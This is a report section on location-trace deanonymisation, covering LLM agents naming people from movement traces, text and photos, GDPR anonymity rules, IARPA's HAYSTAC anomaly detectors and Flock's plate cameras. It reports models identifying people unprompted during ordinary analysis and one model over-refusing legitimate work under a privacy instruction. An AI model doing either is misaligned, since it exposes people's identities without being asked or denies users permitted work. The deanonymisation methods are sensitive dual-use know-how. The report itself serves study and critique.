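The agents named 19 people and were right about 18, a precision of about 95% (first column). They correctly named 18 of the 25 identifiable people, or 72% (first row), and 18 of all 43 participants, or 42%.

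The 95% figure matters most to someone about to act on a name from such a system, while the 72% figure should concern anyone who is easy to find online. A buyer with a batch of traces from people like these would get correct names for about 42% of the traces.

The agents partly succeeded in four of the seven misses. In two, they found the right household, which would give an attacker at least a surname. In the other two, they found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence. A less cautious system would have named 20 people correctly, but it would probably also have named more people wrongly.

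The agents named the wrong person once, after matching a candidate to the wrong address. In another case they got the house number wrong and settled on an unrelated household. Outside an experiment, the people in both cases would have been wrongly linked to three weeks of someone else's movements.

The 95% precision also depends on the base rate, because 58% of this sample was identifiable. The agents gave a wrong name for one of the 18 people who weren't identifiable by name. At the same rates, 1,000 traces from a population in which only 10% of people are identifiable would yield 72 correct names and about 50 wrong ones from the 900 people who aren't identifiable. Precision would fall to 59%. Because this estimate relies on one error among 18 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 27%. But a buyer whose traces include fewer identifiable people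 should expect a larger share of wrong names.

### Registers, housing and online presence

A location trace leads to a building, but an attacker still needs a source that connects the building to a name. In the study by Thees and colleagues, a public residential register listed 19 of the participants, and other websites gave the names and home addresses of 17. Participants with a larger online presence were easier to name, especially those in the register.

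Housing type matters because coordinates rarely show which flat someone lives in. If Joan lives alone in a house, her address leads to one name, but a block of 40 flats leaves 40 households to choose from. The location of her office may then identify her, because probably only one person in the block works at her construction firm. That helps an attacker only if her connection to the firm is public. Among the Swiss participants, 33 were named on a company website and 32 had a LinkedIn profile.

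None of these conditions was necessary for identification. Only 21 participants lived in single-household buildings, so at least four of the 25 identifiable people shared a building with other households. At least six of the 25 weren't in the public register.

The participants were probably unusually easy to find. Three quarters of them appeared on a company website, presumably a far higher share than among cleaners, warehouse workers, pensioners or schoolchildren. The 42% is therefore probably too high for the Swiss population as a whole. It may not apply to other countries, because they differ in what their registers make public.

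Artificial traces could make the task easier than real ones because the researchers scattered the home points around the correct address. A real phone's position can drift towards a neighbour's house, and some people work nights or sleep at a partner's. The artificial traces could also make the task harder, because their leisure stops were false leads. In a real trace those stops would be clues, since a group such as Joan's choir might publish a list of its singers.

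The sample was also small. With 25 identifiable people, a result of 72% is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 88%. The researchers ran each case only once, so they don't know how often a second run would have produced a different answer. Many directory sites block bulk automated queries, which would matter much more with a million traces than with 43.

The study didn't measure how long a person would need for the same task, or how well an ordinary program would do, but the agents almost certainly save labour. Someone who needed only half an hour per trace would spend 500 hours on 1,000 traces, while the agents would cost about $2,240 and run unattended. In the earlier hypothetical case from Mexico City, 100 embassy employees met 20,000 people. If the cartel somehow had a location trace for each of those people, it could run the agents on all the traces for about $45,000. It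 would name fewer than half of the people, even if they were as visible online as the Swiss volunteers.

### Krumm's 172 drivers

Nearly two decades earlier, Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried the same thing without a language model. This is the car GPS experiment that Golle and Partridge cited, and its 172 drivers were Microsoft employees and their adult relatives. Krumm estimated where each driver lived with four simple methods, such as taking the last stop of each day. The best method placed the typical home within about 61 metres. A program then looked up the nearest entry in a free online phone directory. The two most successful methods each named nine drivers, just over 5%, and the least successful named two.

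Comparing 5% with 42% overstates the difference that agents made. Krumm also looked up the drivers' true addresses and found that the directory listed only 33% of them under the right name. It had no entry for 43% of the addresses and gave a different name for 11%, and the other 13% were in buildings with several homes. Even if every home had been located perfectly, the directory would have given the right name for only about 57 drivers. Nine out of 57 is 16%, a fairer figure to compare with the Swiss 72%.

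Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Krumm's receivers were in cars, which people sometimes park some distance from home, and the software that turned coordinates into addresses was poor, whereas the Swiss researchers built their traces outwards from the correct address. Krumm looked up only home addresses, in one directory, while the agents could search the whole web and use the workplace as well. The web also contains far more about people's jobs in 2026 than it did in 2007. A conventional program with today's sources might have closed much of the gap, but nobody has run one on the Swiss traces. Krumm counted the correct names but not the wrong ones, so his study has no precision figure to compare with the Swiss 95%.

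Krumm's tests of possible defences are still useful. Without any protection, the best method found 22 correct home addresses. When Krumm added random noise to every point, the standard deviation had to reach five kilometres before each method found at most one, because the errors largely cancelled out, as with Joan's nightly reports. Deleting the points near home worked only when it removed everything within two kilometres. An agent that starts by finding the home would face the same obstacles as Krumm's program, but it would have better sources if it overcame them.

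### Naming people from what they write

Most research on identification by language models has used text rather than locations. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, occupation and place of residence. GPT-4, the most accurate model, matched the researchers' labels with its first guess 85% of the time. One of the paper's examples of a clue to location is a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. After software removed explicit references to places, accuracy for location was still 55%, down from 86%.

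The models in that study did not name anyone. The researchers created the labels by reading the comments, so the 85% measures agreement with careful readers, who may have been wrong about the users. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times faster. Thees and colleagues had no human comparison of their own, so they rely on this estimate to argue that agents are cheaper than people.

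By 2026 agents could name a person from a description. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, summarised what each user had written and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 251 people and got 226 right, which is 90% of those it named and 67% of all 338 users. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, about the same as a Swiss trace.

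These users were easier to find than most anonymous writers, because people who publish their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to stay anonymous. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the agent is unlikely to make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts. Even if so, precision would be lower for accounts that are harder to identify, as with the Swiss agents.

A harder test used interviews with scientists about their use of AI, published by Anthropic with the names removed. The agent correctly named nine of the 33 scientists, misidentified two, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the nine they counted as correct are not certain.

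They also built a system that matches accounts between two large collections, and its success varied with the material. At 99% precision, it linked 45% of Hacker News users to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. It linked only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities, where people reveal much less about their lives. A location trace is closer to the Hacker News case, since where a person lives and works is about as revealing as anything they could write.

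Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, examined how much the agents add to older methods. Using film ratings from 1,000 Netflix users, they tested whether each method could find a particular user from a few ratings with altered scores and dates. With ratings for only two films, an agent using GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% for a method that specialists had designed by hand and 53% for an agent using Claude 4.5. With eight films, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The language model therefore helped most when there was little data. Location traces contain plenty of data, and matching two detailed records was already easy, so the agents' main contribution there is probably finding the outside information.

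The same team tested this kind of open search on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. An agent with web access identified the people behind ten of 40 histories, and the researchers confirmed each identification from public evidence. They had chosen the 40 because these users kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% success rate isn't an estimate for search histories in general.

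### When nobody asks for a name

Ko and colleagues also found that some models link people to their records without being asked. They created pairs of small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. Some pairs shared details of place and time, such as when a person started work or entered a restricted area. They gave the models each pair with three different tasks: doing an ordinary analysis that didn't require identifying anyone, finding whoever appeared in both tables, and finding a specified person.

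| Model | Ordinary analysis | Find anyone in both tables | Find a specified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 90% | 65% |
| Claude 4.5 | 70% | 85% | 95% |

The percentages show how often each model identified the right person in the 20 place-and-time pairs. The tables had only ten rows each and no near-duplicates, so the task was far easier than searching a real dataset. The first column still shows a risk for organisations that hold pseudonymised records. A transport company could ask an agent an innocent question about commuting and get an answer that names a commuter.

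Adding an instruction to protect privacy nearly eliminated such links. Across all kinds of data, it cut GPT-5's success in finding a specified person from 85% to 2%, and the model remained almost as useful for the legitimate part of the task. Claude 4.5 fell from 98% to 3%, but it also refused so much legitimate work that its usefulness score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45. A company can use an instruction like this to prevent accidental identification, but an attacker would leave it out.

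Safeguards built into the model are harder to avoid, and they may have lowered some of these success rates. Lermen's agent didn't name 22 of the scientists, in some cases because it refused. The Swiss result also depends on how readily one model agreed to help, so a stricter or more permissive version could lower or raise it. Thees and colleagues expect that attackers could soon run much of the process on their own computers, using freely downloadable models. The companies that host commercial models would then be unable to record the searches or block them.

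### Locating photographs

A photograph can reveal where the person in it was, even if they have never shared their phone's location. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs around six Californian cities, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models where each photograph was taken and compared the answers with those of 268 online workers with little experience of the task.

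California's privacy law treats a location as precise if it places someone within 1,850 feet, or about 564 metres. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was that accurate for 20% of the photographs and GPT-5's for 17%, compared with 6% for the workers. When these two models gave an answer, the typical error was between four and five kilometres, compared with 37 kilometres for the workers. Some other models rarely gave a usable location, including GPT-4o (13% of the photographs) and one version of Claude (9%).

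An error of four kilometres is too large to locate a particular home. But the uniqueness studies showed that a few accurate points can single out one trace among millions, and people often post several photographs. An attacker with one correct location in five would still have trouble telling which one was correct. The models were also less accurate for private homes than for pictures of people in public places. The study did not test skilled investigators, who might have outperformed the models.

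Hiding where a photograph was taken is difficult because almost anything in the background can be a clue, including plants, roofs and the style of street signs. Luo and colleagues tried five defences. Blurring the obvious clues left others in view, and random visual noise made little difference until it was strong enough to spoil the picture.

### "Reasonably likely" under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous*, a legal commentary, lists the factors to consider: cost, time, the technology available and how that technology is developing. If the risk of identification is insignificant, the data are anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply.

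Switzerland is outside the EU, but Thees and colleagues measured their result against this test. A cost of $2.24 and a wait of 17 minutes are trivial for almost any company, so a seller of detailed traces can no longer argue that naming the people in them would take too much skilled labour, at least where many of those people are as visible online as the Swiss participants.

Data that show where a named householder sleeps were probably personal data before language-model agents existed, since even Krumm's program could name some drivers with a free directory. Coarser records are harder to classify, such as the Japanese release, whose 500-metre squares may each contain hundreds of homes. The Swiss agents started with points clustered around exact addresses, so their success rate doesn't show whether such coarse records are personal data. Still, a publisher that judged the risk insignificant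 a few years ago, because nobody would spend days identifying one person, should probably reconsider.

Whether data count as personal can also depend on who holds them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned pseudonymised records that an EU banking agency had passed to another organisation. The court held that such data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. A recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone may be able to treat the data as anonymous. Cheap agents make it harder for recipients of detailed location traces to argue this, because anyone with an internet connection now has such means.

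Regulators are revising their guidance in response to the judgment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, took comments on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) until 30 October 2026. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft doesn't require the risk of identification to be zero. The risk can be insignificant if identification is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, cost or effort. A contractual promise counts for less than a legal ban. A ban may deter a company that values its reputation, but someone who stole the data has little reason to obey it.

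The legal definition of personal data is also under negotiation. The European Commission proposed, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, that information should not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, and would not become personal merely because a later recipient could, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. This might let a company treat location traces as anonymous and pass them to someone better able to name the people in them. The company would first have to show that it couldn't identify anyone itself, which is harder now that the tools are so cheap.

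The EU's data protection authorities criticised the proposed definition, and the member states have rejected it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The member states still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament.

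## Software that learns daily routines and flags departures from them

A change in somebody's movements can interest an intelligence agency that doesn't yet know who the person is. In May 2022 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, described a new programme to find such changes automatically. The software from the programme, HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization), is meant to learn what movement is normal for different people, places and times, and to raise an alert when something departs from it.

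### HAYSTAC's aims and status

The main technical obstacle, according to IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022), was a lack of data with the anomalies already marked. Without such data, nobody can count how many anomalies a detector finds or misses. HAYSTAC's solution is a contest in a simulated city, where some teams insert particular activities into the ordinary movement and other teams try to find them. The organisers know which activities were inserted, so they can score the teams looking for them.

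IARPA's current web page for its *HAYSTAC* programme sets two targets. Systems should identify 80% of anomalous activity and generate artificial normal activity that is "only 10% detectable". The 10% refers to how often a detector should catch the artificial movement, not to a false positive rate. IARPA also judges systems on their false alarms, but the page gives no target for these.

IARPA awarded contracts to eight lead organisations, which brought in 27 others, according to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023). IARPA's current page lists only two leads, Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions. Research programmes often drop teams between phases, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean the work went badly. The programme is planned to last 44 months, so it would end around January 2027 if counted from the launch announcement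 in May 2023. The page lists the programme's targets but not whether any team has met them.

### How IBAD describes a day

*IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) describes software that builds a model of daily routines. The software divides each day into equal time slots and assigns each slot an activity, such as home, work or exercise. It then applies topic modelling, a method developed to find the subjects in a collection of documents. It treats each day as a document and each entry, such as "at work at 10 a.m.", as a word, then looks for words that tend to occur together. Each group of words it finds is a template for a kind of day.

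The team ran the software on about 213,000 days from a 2017 American travel survey, one day per person, and set it to produce six templates. These were a nine-to-five workday, a school day, evening or late work, midday exercise and recreation, weekend leisure, and a day at home.

Most real days are mixtures. With only three templates, for work, leisure and staying at home, an ordinary workday with an afternoon shopping trip might come out as 0.7 work, 0.25 leisure and 0.05 home. A neural network reads a person's earlier days and predicts the mixture for a particular date, so it can expect one thing on a Tuesday and another on a Saturday. The anomaly score measures how far the real day was from the prediction:

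score = Σ θₖ × ln(θₖ ÷ θ̂ₖ)

Here θₖ is the share of template *k* in the real day, θ̂ₖ is the predicted share, and Σ is the sum over all templates. A day that matches the prediction exactly scores zero.

Suppose the model predicts 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 for Joan's next Tuesday. If she works a little less and shops a little more (0.6, 0.35 and 0.05), the day scores about 0.025. If she catches flu and stays in bed (0.05, 0.05 and 0.9), it scores about 2.4, nearly a hundred times as much. Her first Wednesday at the kidney clinic would probably score high, but these visits would stop standing out once the model had seen enough of them. The first Wednesday after her father no longer needed to go would probably score high too.

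IBAD ignores where activities happen. If Joan moved to a building firm across town and kept the same hours, it would not flag the change. It also depends on correct activity labels. In a test on real people in Beijing, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 18,739 stops using maps and the timing of each visit. The 18 possible labels included both "health" and "adult care". The correct label for Joan's Wednesdays would be "adult care", but a map showing a kidney clinic suggests "health".

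### Places and companions

The software in *BeSTAD* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses more information about places. It counts features such as buildings, transport and natural areas within 500 metres, one kilometre and two kilometres of each stop, and combines these counts with the time of the visit. It sorts trips into six clusters and builds a profile of each person from an earlier period that records how often each kind of trip occurs, which kind tends to follow which, and how varied the trips are. It builds a second profile from a later period and scores the differences. It therefore flags people whose habits have changed over weeks, whereas IBAD flags single days.

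*CoBAD* (Wen, Cao and Akoglu, 2025) models who is with whom. It counts two people as together when their stops overlap in time and are close in space. Some of these meetings are hidden during training, and the model learns to fill them in. It can then flag an unexpected companion or the absence of an expected one. In one example, CoBAD flags a simulated person who spends the night at home as usual while a family member, who is normally there too, visits a childcare centre.

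A model that detects unusual group patterns is closest to what an observer of the Tehran compound would have wanted, since one such pattern is several officials' drivers arriving together at an odd hour. None of the reports on that operation describes such a model.

IARPA funded CoBAD and BeSTAD under the same contract. The money probably came from its HAYSTAC programme, because two of BeSTAD's authors work at Novateur, one of HAYSTAC's lead contractors, though neither paper's acknowledgement mentions the programme. The IBAD paper has no funding acknowledgement after its conclusion, where the other two have theirs. IARPA also funded *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2026), whose detector covers months of movement. One of the three datasets used to test it is private and can't be redistributed, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the testing.

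### How well the detectors did

The teams report two measures. AUROC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision comes from going down the ranked list, noting the precision at each true anomaly, and averaging. It falls when anomalies are rare, and AUROC doesn't. (CoBAD's team used a nearly identical measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.)

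| Software | Test data | What it ranked | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeSTAD | 6,000 simulated people, Los Angeles | People | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| CoBAD | Two sets of 20,000 simulated people, Tokyo | Single stops | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| CoBAD | The same | People | 0.58 | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| IBAD | 200,000 simulated people, Los Angeles | Days | 0.79 to 0.89 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| IBAD | 70 real people, Beijing | Days | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.12 |

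The rows come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other, but the contrast between the last two columns holds in every row. For single stops, CoBAD's AUROC of 0.76 looks respectable, but its average precision of 0.02 means that false flags heavily outnumber true ones. That precision is still about 20 times better than guessing, because only about one stop in a thousand was anomalous. For whole people, CoBAD barely beat guessing. Its average precision on the first Tokyo set was 0.17, while guessing would score about 0.12 because 12% of the people were anomalous.

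Xie and colleagues partly defend BeSTAD's low precision on the grounds that the software flags any large change in routine, including changes that the dataset's makers never marked as anomalies. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that BeSTAD can't distinguish the changes somebody is looking for from other large changes.

IBAD's gains over older software were small on the simulated data. Isolation Forest, a general-purpose method from 2008 that was not designed around human routines, scored an AUROC of 0.887 in one test, against 0.890 for IBAD, and slightly beat IBAD in another. On the Beijing data, a 2024 method called TOD4Traj had a higher AUROC than IBAD in all three tests. IBAD was more consistent than either, ranking first or second on 11 of 12 measures. Another advantage is that an analyst can see which template caused a flag. BeSTAD did no better than chance when IBAD's team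 ran it on the simulated days, though this was a harsh test for software designed to compare long periods.

### Planted anomalies

None of these tests contained a known real threat. CoBAD's team planted its anomalies by adding simulated people to gatherings where they didn't belong, removing them from ones where they did, or bringing strangers together. Wen and colleagues explain that no large dataset of real movements both records who people were with and labels anomalies, and that labelling one by hand would take too much expert time.

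IBAD created anomalies by splicing, which replaced one day in a person's record with another of their own days (such as a weekend day in place of a weekday) or with somebody else's. Other people's days were easier to detect. IBAD kept a replacement only if its template mixture differed enough from the original's. This guarantees a difference to detect, but it also selects the anomalies with the same templates that IBAD uses to detect them, which probably inflates its measured performance.

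The scores also fell on data from real people. Azarijoo and colleagues suggest that the Beijing records were harder because they covered only 70 people and had many missing days. This explanation is plausible, but a stolen or purchased dataset would often have gaps too. When the team reused the American survey's templates on the Beijing records, IBAD's AUROC was 0.63 for days spliced in from other people and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for days from the same person.

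Simulated people are also a poor guide because whoever plants the anomaly has to guess what a threat looks like. Somebody planning an attack might hold unusual meetings or might keep to their usual routine. To measure detection properly, researchers would need the movements of many real attackers in the weeks before they acted, along with those of everybody else. None of the three teams had this data, so their results can't show how the methods would perform on real threats. HAYSTAC's contest should be a harder test than a fixed dataset because some of its teams are trying to outwit the detectors, but those teams are also guessing how a real attacker would behave.

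HAYSTAC's other aim, to generate movement that looks normal, faces a similar difficulty. *TrajGenAgent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that generates ordinary-looking movement traces. Its developers tested the traces with BeSTAD and another detector, ICAD. The traces were generally harder to distinguish from real ones than those of two rival generators, though results on a simpler dataset were more mixed. A detector can miss an artificial trace because the trace is realistic or because the detector is weak, and BeSTAD's results elsewhere make the second explanation hard to rule out.

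### Predicting the next place

Most of these detectors predict what a person will do and flag what they failed to predict, so they are limited partly by how well behaviour can be predicted. In 2010 the physicist Chaoming Song and colleagues estimated, from three months of phone records for 50,000 people, that human movement is up to 93% predictable. That figure is a theoretical ceiling for a perfect algorithm, though people sometimes quote it as though software could achieve it. The records located people only to the nearest phone mast and included all the hours they spent asleep at home. Simply guessing the mast that a person used most often at that hour was right about 70% of the time.

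Simple rules can also be nearly as accurate as recent models. When CoBAD predicted which companion a simulated person would be with, its top choice was right 93% of the time in one Tokyo dataset and 95% in the other. Choosing whoever the person had met most often was right 88 to 89% of the time, four to six percentage points below CoBAD, and even a random choice among the candidates was right 74% of the time.

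Gaps in the data are a bigger problem. ICAD predicts the activity, travel time and departure time of each next visit, and treats a bad prediction as a sign of an anomaly. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78 on the simulated days but between 0.48 and 0.57 on the Beijing ones, roughly what guessing would give. Azarijoo and colleagues attribute this to its need for an unbroken series of visits. Even with complete records, a model that uses only a person's past movements can't predict which new place they will visit. At best it can predict that they are likely to go somewhere new, which makes it less useful to an agency that cares most about new places.

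### A million people and 100 true cases

Suppose an agency monitors a million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The resulting list contains 90 planners and 9,999 other people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged are planning an attack.

A better model can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what gets better:

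| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (90% detection, 1% false positives) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The agency first narrows the million to 10,000 people, including all 100 planners | 90 | 99 | 48% |

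Perfect detection would barely change the list of flags. Cutting false positives a hundredfold would make almost half the flags correct. Using other evidence to choose whom to monitor would do the same without improving the model. The Mexican cartel had this advantage when it followed an FBI official instead of the whole embassy. Without a false positive rate, HAYSTAC's 80% detection target gives little indication of how many flags would be correct.

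The example assumes more accurate software than the published results show. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would normally have an AUROC of about 0.95 or more, and none of the three reached that. At IBAD's best result, 0.89, an average of 11% of ordinary days would rank as more anomalous than a given spliced day, or 110,000 in a million.

False flags accumulate when the software checks everybody daily. With a 1% false positive rate each day and independent errors, an ordinary person has a 26% chance of at least one flag in a 30-day month, which comes to about 260,000 people in a population of one million. In practice the errors would cluster on people with irregular lives, so fewer people would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. The same arithmetic applies to software that alerts police to unusual driving and to SKYNET, an American programme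 that scored phone users in Pakistan, both of which later sections examine.

Narrowing a million people to a list of 10,089 saves an agency a lot of work if the second check is easy and harmless, such as a search of records it already holds. The harm depends on what happens to the people on the list between the first flag and the second check.

### Unusual and suspicious

Azarijoo and colleagues list care of older people, monitoring of cognitive decline, psychiatric health, child safety, fraud detection and public safety among the uses of such software. Care of older people is probably the best of these. An older woman who usually goes out every morning and hasn't left the house for two days may have fallen. Her daughter wants to know about the change itself, whatever caused it, and can check on her with a phone call. The software watches one person, who can agree to it, and a false alarm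 takes a few minutes to clear up.

IARPA emphasises emergencies. People flee a disaster while first responders move towards it, and a broken bridge diverts traffic, so movement can reveal an event that nobody has observed directly. But detecting such events rarely requires learning individual routines. In the Nagoya data, the fall in total activity was enough to reveal Typhoon Hagibis, and a headcount protected by differential privacy would have shown it too. IARPA also mentions civil unrest, where an ambulance service could use an alert to avoid a crowd, but a government could use the same alert to find it.

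Searching for individual threats is much harder to justify, because most departures from routine have ordinary explanations. IBAD gives the example of a schoolteacher who visits an industrial zone on a workday, with a footnote to Walter White, the chemistry teacher who makes drugs in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Most real teachers who make that trip are doing something like collecting a car from a garage. Xie and colleagues worry that a cruder model would flag a healthcare worker on night shifts for commuting at midnight. Comparing people with their own past, as BeSTAD does, solves that problem for someone who has always worked nights, but it would still flag a nurse who had just started.

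Such a model also flags people with stable jobs and homes less often than people who work irregular shifts, share custody of a child or have no fixed place to sleep. None of the three teams reported false positive rates by group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

IARPA presents HAYSTAC partly as a way to protect privacy. It says that understanding normal movement separates anomalous movement from movement that "maintains an expectation of privacy". But the software has to process everybody's movements to learn what is normal. A person's most private trips are also often unusual. For most people, a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer would be a departure from routine.

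## Flock's licence-plate cameras and searchable video

Some American police already get automatic alerts about cars whose travel looks unusual. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells roadside cameras and plate-reading software, offers such alerts. The 176 plate readers in Norfolk described earlier are Flock's. The company's basic service finds a particular car, but newer features let police search for people by their appearance or drivers by their movements.

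### What the cameras record and for how long

Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras, Watford (2026) reported for the news service Stateline. They photograph every passing vehicle, whether or not anyone is looking for it. Besides the plate, the software identifies the make, colour, body type, direction of travel, damage, unusual wheels and bumper stickers, according to a ZDNET article quoted by beSpacific. An officer with only half a plate number can therefore search for a grey hatchback with a dented door.

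The cameras send their pictures over the mobile network to Flock's servers, where authorised users can search them. Police also receive an alert when a camera reads a plate connected to a stolen car, a missing person or an arrest warrant. For these alerts, the software only checks the plate against a list and does not assess anybody's driving.

Flock says its customers, which include businesses as well as police departments, own the data. Customers can give other agencies access to their cameras, so one search can cover thousands of separate camera networks.

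In August 2026, Flock cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, as its chief executive announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). The new figure is a recommendation, and agencies can still choose their own period. Shorter retention makes a person's routine harder to infer. In 30 days, cameras near Joan's office and the kidney clinic could record about 17 of her working mornings and four or five of her Wednesday visits. In seven days, they could record four mornings and one Wednesday visit, which would look like a single errand.

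Flock's Evidence Mode lets police keep data for longer by tying a search to a case number. The American Civil Liberties Union of San Diego & Imperial Counties, which wanted a 48-hour limit on retention, said the change could be a step in the right direction if Evidence Mode keeps only the records that police think are evidence. If it keeps everything an officer searches, a broad search could preserve the movements of many people unrelated to the case.

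### How software makes video searchable

Raw video is hard to search because a computer stores it as pixels. To make it searchable, a model first draws a box around each person or vehicle in a frame, a step called detection. If the box holds a car, another model finds the plate and reads its characters. Matching the car across two cameras then only requires comparing two short pieces of text, although one misread character can lead police to somebody else's car.

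People have no plates, so software compares the embeddings of their pictures, as it does with faces. If each embedding is scaled to a length of one, a common measure of similarity is

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

where *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that each list has only two numbers. One camera's picture of Joan gives (0.8, 0.6), and another's gives (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger whose picture gives (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.6 to the first picture, so the software ranks Joan's second picture higher. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers.

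The software can always produce a closest match, even when the person an operator is looking for never passed a camera. The operator can set a minimum similarity to avoid this, but a high minimum will also reject true matches.

Searching by verbal description uses the same idea. Developers train a model on captioned pictures until the embedding of a phrase lies close to the embeddings of pictures that fit it. Flock's version is called FreeForm. 404 Media, a technology news site, reviewed FreeForm searches in which police looked for people, including one for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Some of the searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their political views, and some covered many hundreds of cameras. Even a perfect search for the orange vest would return everyone on one of Joan's building sites, because a description like that fits many people.

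### How accurate matching across cameras is

Researchers often test person matching on Market-1501, a collection of pictures from six cameras outside a supermarket at a Beijing university. Since about 2021, the top match from good models has been correct roughly 95% of the time. But the people generally wear the same clothes in every picture, and the models were trained on other pictures from the same cameras.

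Software that recognises people by their appearance does much worse when they change clothes. In 2022 Xinqian Gu and colleagues tested a model they had designed to cope with this. With 71 people to choose from, its first choice was right every time if the person wore the same outfit in both pictures, and about 55% of the time if they had changed. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but clothing covers most of a person's body and is often the clearest thing in a street picture. It is therefore much easier to follow Joan through town on one afternoon than to recognise her the next day in different clothes.

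Poor pictures have a similar effect. Distance, darkness and rain hide the details that distinguish people, so the embedding depends more on things like coat colour. Models are also less accurate in new places because they learn partly from the angle, lighting and typical clothing in their training pictures. A model trained on summer crowds, for example, may not have learned to tell apart two people in black winter coats.

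Larger populations contain more lookalikes. Suppose each stranger has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking more like Joan's first picture than her own second picture does. Among 71 people, the software would rank Joan first 93% of the time (0.999⁷⁰). Among 1,000 people this would fall to 37%, and among 10,000 to almost zero. Real accuracy falls more slowly because some people look far more distinctive than others. The "tail complexity" in the earlier scaling law describes this variation. Software can shorten the list of candidates by ruling out anyone who couldn't have walked from one camera to the next in time.

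Errors also accumulate along a route. If software is right 95% of the time at each handover between cameras, and the errors are independent, it follows the correct person through ten handovers only about 60% of the time. After one mistake, it follows the wrong person for the rest of the route. A licence plate lets the software identify a car again at every camera, which is one reason cars are much easier to follow than pedestrians.

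The reporting on FreeForm gives no error rate for it, so there is no way to tell how often its results mislead police.

### One stolen camera and 60 exposed ones

In September 2026, hackers gave journalists a near-complete copy of the data inside a Flock camera they had taken from above a road. Cox (2026) reported the findings in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, part of a joint investigation by 404 Media and WIRED. Much of the most sensitive storage remained encrypted. The readable part included 27,321 silent video clips, each one or two seconds long, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026).

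The camera's logs covered about 21 days across several periods. In that time it took roughly 1.6 million pictures of 50,200 vehicles, or nearly 2,400 vehicles a day. It took about 28 pictures of a typical car, then selected and cropped the useful ones before sending them on. Flock's servers appeared to read the plates and identify the vehicles' features.

When the investigators tested the camera's software on the clips, it also detected people in 11 of them, all on motorcycles. This is a tiny share, presumably because the camera pointed at a road. The test shows that the software can detect people, but not that this camera followed pedestrians. The plate detector sometimes mistook bumper stickers for plates, and once an American flag patch on a saddlebag. The investigators found no evidence of active facial recognition.

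Flock replied that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the problem through its official channel, and that it did not have enough detail to assess the claims. The clips seem to contradict its earlier statement that physical access would not expose footage because images stay on a camera only briefly after upload.

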